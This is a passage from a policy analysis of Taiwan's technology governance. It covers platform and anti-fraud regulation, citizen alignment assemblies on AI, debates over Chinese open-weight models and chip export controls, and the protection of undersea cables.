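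Parliament instead passed amendments in 2019 that punish harmful falsehoods in particular fields, such as epidemics and food safety. Police also used an older public-order law against individuals, including a student who had posted a false story about Chinese buses rescuing tourists from a flooded Japanese airport. The judge in that case found that the rumour had not endangered anyone's life. Such cases affect Taiwanese citizens who post rumours, but rarely any foreign government that may be spreading them.

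The regulator, the National Communications Commission, tried again in 2022 with the Digital Intermediary Services Act, modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. The draft would have made large platforms publish reports on the content they removed. It also included emergency powers to restrict content and a procedure for labelling false information. Hioe (2022) reported doubts about how users would appeal and which agencies would judge content. In Just Security's *The Tightrope Walk of Democratic Defense*, You-Hao Lai attributes the bill's failure to opposition parties, which equated the emergency powers with state censorship.

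That is only part of the explanation, because the DPP held the presidency and a parliamentary majority at the time. Kao Chia-yu, a DPP legislator, said the government would restrict free speech only "over her dead body". Lin, a volunteer on the fact-checking site Cofacts, quotes a newspaper report that the DPP premier held up the bill and the regulator postponed its next public hearing. Parliament never debated the draft.

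### The anti-fraud law

The government made more progress by treating fraudulent advertising separately from political speech. Amendments in May 2023 required online investment advertisers to verify their identity and made platforms liable in some cases. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, said in a conversation published by SayIt (2023) that if Facebook ignored a warning about a fake advertisement and a user then lost a million dollars, Meta owed the user that amount.

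A year later, the cabinet approved a wider package, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). It required multinational platforms that sell advertising to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content, or face heavy fines and possible suspension. Parliament passed it that July as the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act.

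Platforms have changed their behaviour in Taiwan as a result. A Reuters reporter who tried to place test scam advertisements on Meta's services could not run them in Taiwan or Singapore because both require advertiser verification, according to the Taipei Times. Internal documents reported by Carrier Management (2025) show that Meta planned to delay verification elsewhere unless new laws required it. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes this to Meta's estimate that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%.

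The size of the fall in fraud is less clear. Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, told a committee of the Senate of Canada (2026) that impersonation and deepfake advertisements fell by more than 90% during 2025. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. The figures cover different kinds of advertisement and different periods, so both could be right. Meta's documents also show that blocked advertisements ran more often in other countries, so some of the scam advertising moved abroad.

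Tu had said that platforms often "just don't bother" with Taiwan's rules. The anti-fraud law suggests that they comply when the duty is specific and the penalty is large. But fraud is easier to regulate than propaganda because it is easier to prove. A celebrity can confirm that she never endorsed an investment, and a victim can prove a loss, but there is no equivalent test for a misleading story about American arms sales.

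In 2025 the government nevertheless used the anti-fraud law for security purposes, blocking RedNote, a Chinese social media platform with more than three million users in Taiwan. You-Hao Lai writes that the law was the only tool available, although its drafters had not designed it to counter foreign manipulation. Lai also writes that critics called the block ineffective and disproportionate.

Those who want more regulation argue that speech is not free without it. The journalism scholar Hung Chen-ling told the Taipei Times in 2024 that free speech was "at the mercy of giant platforms and business interests". Lai would make access to the Taiwanese market conditional on data protection, transparent algorithms and a duty to detect coordinated manipulation. He prefers rules about behaviour because officials would not have to decide what is true. They would still have to decide which accounts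 are coordinated, and detection methods are weakest at that task, so the independent judicial review he demands is essential. He also wants large democracies to adopt matching rules, since Taiwan's market gives it limited leverage over a foreign company.

### Hsu's and Tang's routes to international norms

Hsu has said little about what international AI rules should contain. WestExec's biography describes him as a commentator on technology and geopolitics, and on Politics Possible he discussed AI mainly in terms of national computing capacity. How he might influence those rules has to be inferred from the alliance he proposed with Reynolds, in which governments and chip companies would develop technical standards together. The alliance's strengths are that governments can enforce what they agree on and that Taiwan's chips give them a reason to include Taiwan.

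Its weakness is that it depends on Washington. At a 2026 workshop reported by the Ivey Business School, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said that the United States had largely stopped leading on AI norms. He saw an opening for middle powers such as Canada and Australia. An alliance led by the United States might therefore give Taiwan a voice on supply chains but very little say in how governments should audit AI systems or protect people from them.

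Tang begins with citizens, using "alignment assemblies" in which a sample of the public deliberates on how AI should behave or how governments should regulate it. Tang's ministry held four, with OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. The best known took place online in March 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* records the procedure. The ministry sent 200,000 random text messages, received 1,760 valid responses and selected 447 people. They read briefing material, deliberated in groups of about ten, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after.

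Tang told the Canadian senators that the participants were "statistically the same" as the wider population and that more than 85% backed a package of joint liability for platforms, verification of advertisers, and slower connections for foreign platforms that ignore the rules. The ministry's record only partly supports this. The organisers matched the sample by age, sex and region, but 88% of participants had at least a college education. About 85% supported large fines for platforms that misuse AI, but joint liability and slower connections do not appear in the published results.

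Tang has also said that the bundle "became law" and that regulation came two months after the assembly. The cabinet approved its package within two months, but parliament took four. Identity checks and liability for investment advertisements had been law since 2023. The assembly probably gave public backing to a policy the government was already pursuing.

The deliberation produced information that an ordinary poll would have missed. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56% after deliberation, while support for fines fell by only four points. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly* reports that Tang presented the findings to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also reports that the companies were positive about submitting their models to Taiwan's evaluation centre, though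 that is not a commitment to do so.

Tang proposes "interoperable governance" as a way to gain influence abroad. Countries would keep their own laws but use compatible standards for audits, incident reports and provenance, the record of where an image or video came from. Tang would also divide international participation into layers, such as data-sharing, standard-setting and joint exercises, so that Taiwan could join the ones it could contribute to without first settling its diplomatic status. Tang says Japan is considering similar rules on advertisers and that California has used similar methods of deliberation.

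Taiwan can already use this route. Tang addressed the Canadian committee as an individual. In January 2026 Tang also hosted a forum in Taipei for local governments and international organisations from three continents, according to Boston Global Forum's *Minister Lin Chia-lung touts “tech governance” at AI x Democracy Forum*. But other governments can listen and then do nothing. Tang told the senators that principles need enforceable duties behind them, and Taiwan's own AI Fundamental Act places almost none on companies, so the anti-fraud law is the stronger example to offer abroad.

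Taiwan and the United States are founding members of the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which You-Hao Lai suggests using to coordinate rules on data that platforms send to China. The forum would give Taiwan a formal role alongside Washington, as Hsu wants, and let each member keep its own domestic law, as Tang proposes.

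## The Hudson years: Chinese AI models, chip tools and undersea cables, 2024–2026

In 2026, Hsu wrote two essays about whose AI models the rest of the world will use, a question he had hardly touched at Harvard. The essays, published in the New York Times and the conservative news site the Daily Caller, are both about open-weight models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during its training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and charges for access. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

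### Beijing's talks on restricting its models

In the New York Times essay *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, Hsu writes that the Chinese government has spent three years giving away its most capable AI, and that this generosity was "always temporary". He expects Washington to respond with a ban of its own, and thinks that would be a mistake. He argues that America and its allies should instead build open-weight models at scale and publish improved versions at regular intervals, so that developers who adopt an American model know a successor is coming.

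Hsu's evidence is that Chinese officials have reportedly met leading AI companies. According to a July Reuters report, summarised by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), China's Commerce Ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

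Hsu is therefore more certain than the evidence justifies, though others share his expectation. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. The title of the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests a middle course, with rules that vary by model. If Beijing withheld only its strongest models, the cheaper ones would still compete with American releases, and the opening Hsu sees for the United States would be smaller.

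He also gives the state too much credit. Companies release these models for their own commercial reasons. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that government support contributed substantially to their success but was not the only cause. They also considered it uncertain whether companies could keep making money from models they give away. American developers would face the same problem if they committed to releasing free models on a regular schedule.

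Hsu had good reason to expect talk of a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration has floated one, and American technology companies large and small have protested, according to KrASIA's *Why open weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*. His alternative was not unusual either, as Jamison (2026) had proposed much the same in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, published on 14 July.

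### The safety objection to open weights

The main objection to Hsu's recommendation is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can block a customer who uses it to plan a cyberattack, or fix a fault for all users at once. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither, and Hedlin writes that users can often easily remove the model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. CNAS warns that if a government misjudges a model's dangers and allows its release, malicious users anywhere could adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design. This risk applies to American models as much as Chinese ones.

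Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) argues for restricting Chinese models in particular. It describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a cheap model with sophisticated coding skills and few guardrails, which has alarmed national security officials. Hsu opposes a general ban, but under his position the government could still test Chinese models and keep them off sensitive networks.

In his Daily Caller essay, Hsu answers the safety objection by supporting open models only "where safety allows" and saying that not every frontier model should be open immediately. Others go further in supporting open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that penalising them would leave leadership in open models to other countries. Hedlin accepts that open models carry special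 risks but wants Washington to make safer American ones a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese models.

The Brookings argument is strongest for an organisation that wants to inspect a model and keep its data on its own machines. It is weaker when the threat is deliberate misuse by the user. Hsu does not say who would decide when a model is safe enough to release, or by what test. His two essays are also in tension here, because a developer that has promised a new model every few months will be under pressure to release it even if testing finds a serious danger.

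### Hsu's argument that chip policy is too narrow

In the Daily Caller essay *America’s AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, Hsu criticises policymakers who treat computing power as the place where America can hold China back. He argues that chips are only part of a "stack" that includes memory, energy, cloud services, models, applications and devices such as phones and cars. He expects developers to choose models that are cheap and easy to modify. If those models run best on Chinese chips, he argues, customers will come to depend on Chinese hardware too, and China will be "writing the rules of the next tech boom".

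Hsu reports that Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in both monthly and total downloads, and that Microsoft is considering hosting a version of DeepSeek as a cheaper option for its customers. Variants of DeepSeek's V4 model now run on Huawei chips. Huawei's vehicle unit shipped more than 420,000 AI chips for smart driving in the first half of 2026. Hsu admits that reliable data on market share are hard to find. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one company can serve millions of people from a single copy and a hobbyist can download ten models and use none.

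Other sources support his general picture. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) describes Chinese models as offering 90% of an American model's capabilities at lower prices. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a House committee, describes a Chinese policy that covers everything from chips to applications and aims to spread AI through the economy. A Lawfare article compares open weights with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold to poorer countries, which gave the companies entry to those markets and left customers such as Ethiopia dependent on Chinese suppliers.

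Some Chinese scholars hope for this result. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries that accept China's open models will also accept the technical standards and governance norms attached to them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". It may work for software standards, which are hard to change once developers have built on them. It is less likely to work for rules on how a model behaves, because users can retrain an open-weight model.

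The weakest step in Hsu's argument is the one from models to hardware. A Chinese open-weight model can also run on Nvidia's chips. If Microsoft hosted DeepSeek, it would earn the hosting fees, probably using American processors. Huawei also makes too few chips to supply the world. Its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and CFR expects China's own shortage to get worse as demand grows. Open weights partly get around this shortage, because foreign users supply their own chips. That supports Hsu's point that chip controls cannot stop Chinese models from spreading, but it makes a worldwide market for Huawei hardware less likely.

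The first of Hsu's four recommendations is the qualified support for open models. The second is to make the best open models run best on American and allied chips, and the third is to provide the software that developers need to use them. The second and third could work even if American models don't win, since engineers can adapt any published model to American hardware.

The fourth is to avoid "diffusion rules that fence in American models while Chinese alternatives spread". The phrase recalls the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips across much of the world. Dropping a broad rule also has risks. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), the Commerce Department acknowledged in May that its abrupt suspension of the rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a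 year.

### Selling AI chips to China: 2024 and 2026 compared

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is a powerful chip but considerably slower than Nvidia's newest. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls*, officials approve sales case by case, exports to China may not exceed half of what American customers buy, sellers must check their customers to prevent military use, and the US government takes 25% of the price.

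In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground*, a 2026 essay for the Washington Times, Hsu welcomed the change. He called it "a sensible judgment" that denying China individual chips no longer mattered as much. He wrote that data centres, power supply and the speed of deployment would decide the next phase of the competition. The table compares his statements with the 2024 article he wrote with Reynolds.

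| Issue | Hsu and Reynolds, 2024 | Hsu alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI chips to China | Allow "monitored yet unrestricted" sales of high-end chips | Approves of lifting the limits on H200-class chips |
| Main reason | A ban would push China to make its own chips and weaken the silicon shield | Denying individual chips matters less; broad restrictions push developers towards Chinese models and hardware |
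| What to restrict | Military uses and chipmaking equipment, but not AI itself | "Targeted controls" for "frontier capability" |
| Threat to cut off supply | Central to the plan | Absent from the Daily Caller essay |
| Taiwan's security | The purpose of the policy | Absent from the Daily Caller essay |

Hsu still favours selling AI chips to China, but his emphasis has changed from protecting Taiwan to winning customers for American technology, perhaps because he was addressing American readers, or because Reynolds helped write the earlier article. It is unclear whether he still wants unrestricted sales of Nvidia's best chips. The H200 policy he praised caps the volume of sales, and "frontier capability" could refer to the newest chips, the strongest models or the machines that make chips.

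He has also acknowledged that controls work to some extent, telling a congressional advisory commission in March 2026 that "U.S. export controls have constrained China's progress" in cutting-edge semiconductors (Hsu's testimony, *Part of Your World*). This is compatible with his approval of H200 sales if he thinks the restrictions that matter are those on equipment, but he has not said so explicitly.

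ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supports the sales because they take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. It opposes the 25% charge for the same reasons. FDD argues that imports will instead help China end its dependence, because they relieve its chip shortage while it completes its move to domestic chips. Brookings reports that Beijing approved some imports on conditions designed to maintain the drive for self-reliance, which fits FDD's argument.

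Two of Hsu's colleagues at Hudson defend strict controls. Sobolik says in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* that China has already used American chips for military training. Feith told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that export controls were important to preserving America's advantage. The disagreement is partly about how soon AI will become decisive. If a lead of a year or two could settle the competition, every processor sold to China hurts the United States. If AI spreads gradually, like electricity, long-term market share matters more, and Hsu's position is easier to defend.

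### *Tools of Leverage* and the machines that make chips

Hsu's next major publication, *Tools of Leverage: Preserving US and Allied Leadership in Semiconductor Equipment*, written with Heberto Limas-Villers, returns to chipmaking equipment. Hudson scheduled its launch for 7 December 2026. According to the announcement, on the page for Hudson Institute's *US-Taiwan AI Cooperation and Challenges* (2025), the discussion will cover the wide range of companies that make chip tools and China's attempt to displace and overtake the United States.

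Chipmaking machines give allies more lasting leverage than chips do. A factory builds a chip in hundreds of steps, laying down thin films, printing patterns on them with light, etching the patterns and measuring the results. A missing machine at one critical step can hold up the whole process. Only a few companies make the most advanced machines, mostly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Unlike a stockpile of processors, a chip factory needs spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so suppliers keep some influence after the sale.

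But this leverage depends on cooperation. Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that existing US controls encourage China to develop its own tools and buy more from suppliers in other countries, which harms the American companies that lead the industry. If the United States bans a sale and Japan doesn't, a Japanese company may get the order. Pottinger (2023) considers in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* whether the United States should join Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands in restricting much more than the most advanced equipment, to prolong China's reliance on imported chips. Hsu's 2024 alliance was meant to settle such questions jointly.

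The argument about equipment also tests Hsu's reasoning on chips. He and Reynolds opposed a chip ban because it would push China to make its own, and Reinsch makes the same argument about tools. One possible answer is that lithography machines are much harder to copy than processors, so a ban on them would delay China longer. An article in Just Security supports this distinction, arguing that controls on advanced equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, though they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

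### Undersea cables and satellites

Hsu has also applied his case for allied cooperation to Taiwan's communications. In September 2023 he and Richard Y.K. Chen published an essay on satellites. In March 2026 he testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, mainly about the undersea cables that satellites would have to back up.

Taiwan has 24 undersea cables, according to Hsu's testimony, of which 14 connect it to other countries and ten connect the main island to smaller Taiwanese islands. They come ashore at about eight landing stations, concentrated near New Taipei City and Kaohsiung. Taiwan has no cable repair ship of its own, and repairs worldwide take more than 40 days on average.

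Hsu described cable cutting as grey-zone pressure, meaning hostile acts short of open war. In February 2023, a Chinese fishing boat and then a Chinese cargo ship cut the two cables to the Matsu Islands within six days. The islands' 14,000 residents had slow internet for more than 50 days, because the microwave backup carried 2.2 gigabits per second and normal demand was eight to nine. In January 2025, a Tanzanian-flagged ship with a Chinese crew switched off its tracking system and dragged its anchor over a cable that links Taiwan to the United States. The next month, the Togolese-flagged *Hongtai 58* cut a cable to the Penghu Islands.

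It is hard to prove that a crew cut a cable on purpose, because anchors and fishing gear also break cables by accident. Between 100 and 200 cable faults occur worldwide each year. Hsu told the commission that losing two cables in six days without a natural disaster was not a coincidence, but his own figures weaken this argument. He said that cables to Matsu broke 12 times in 2023. If 12 breaks happened at random times in a year, there would be about a 90% chance that at least two came within six days of each other.

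The ships' behaviour is better evidence. The *Hongtai 58* had used two other names and had also been registered in Andorra and Tanzania. But a smuggler might hide a ship's identity the same way, and Chinese police have claimed that two Taiwanese smugglers were running the ship. A Taiwanese court sentenced its Chinese captain to three years in prison for sabotage, but his conviction does not show that Beijing ordered the sabotage.

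Hsu also warned that cutting three groups of cables near the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan, could remove 99% of the island's bandwidth. His source is an article on the website EditorialGE, and the figure is hard to reconcile with his own description of cables landing in the north. A smaller loss would still be serious, since he cites an estimate in his testimony that a digital cutoff would cost Taiwan about $55 million a day.

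Satellites could replace only a small part of the capacity of Taiwan's undersea cables, which carry more than 100 terabits per second. SpaceX's Starlink is unavailable because talks failed over a Taiwanese rule requiring a local partner with majority ownership. Hsu is also wary of Elon Musk's business interests in China. Taiwan plans to launch six of its own satellites from 2026, but continuous coverage would take hundreds. It has also turned to the operators OneWeb and Astranis and set up about 700 satellite hotspots for government agencies, hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Hsu said Ukraine is a misleading comparison because its western regions kept their land cables to Poland and other neighbours.

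He asked Congress to pass and fund the Taiwan Undersea Cable Resilience Initiative Act (S. 2222), which would support monitoring, faster repairs, intelligence sharing and stronger cables. He also wanted:

- a surveillance network that shares data with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia
- more repair ships in the western Pacific
- sanctions on ship owners and on the flag registries that help them
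- a new treaty to replace the 1884 convention on submarine cables
- American support for Taiwan's satellites
- joint drills with Taiwan's coast guard

Members of Congress introduced another bill in April. Hsu advised Taiwan to set up a standing task force and build its own repair capability, possibly with Japan.

The repair ships and backup links are the most practical of these ideas because they help whether sabotage, an accident or an earthquake cut the cable. Sanctions require evidence against a particular ship or registry, but not proof that Beijing directed the damage. Hsu calls for "proportionate consequences" for systematic attacks, and imposing those on China would require such proof. The treaty would be hardest to achieve because it would need the agreement of the countries whose flags these ships fly, and Taiwan's diplomatic isolation would complicate its participation.

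The cable plan calls for ships, patrols, shared data and money from Congress, which makes it more specific than the technology security alliance, which would have brought officials and chip companies together to consult. Some of this cooperation already exists. When the cable linking Taiwan, Japan and the United States broke, a repair ship from the Japanese company KDDI helped restore it within two weeks. Japan has its own reason to help because its cables face similar threats, and neither country has to settle its policy on selling chips to China before cooperating.
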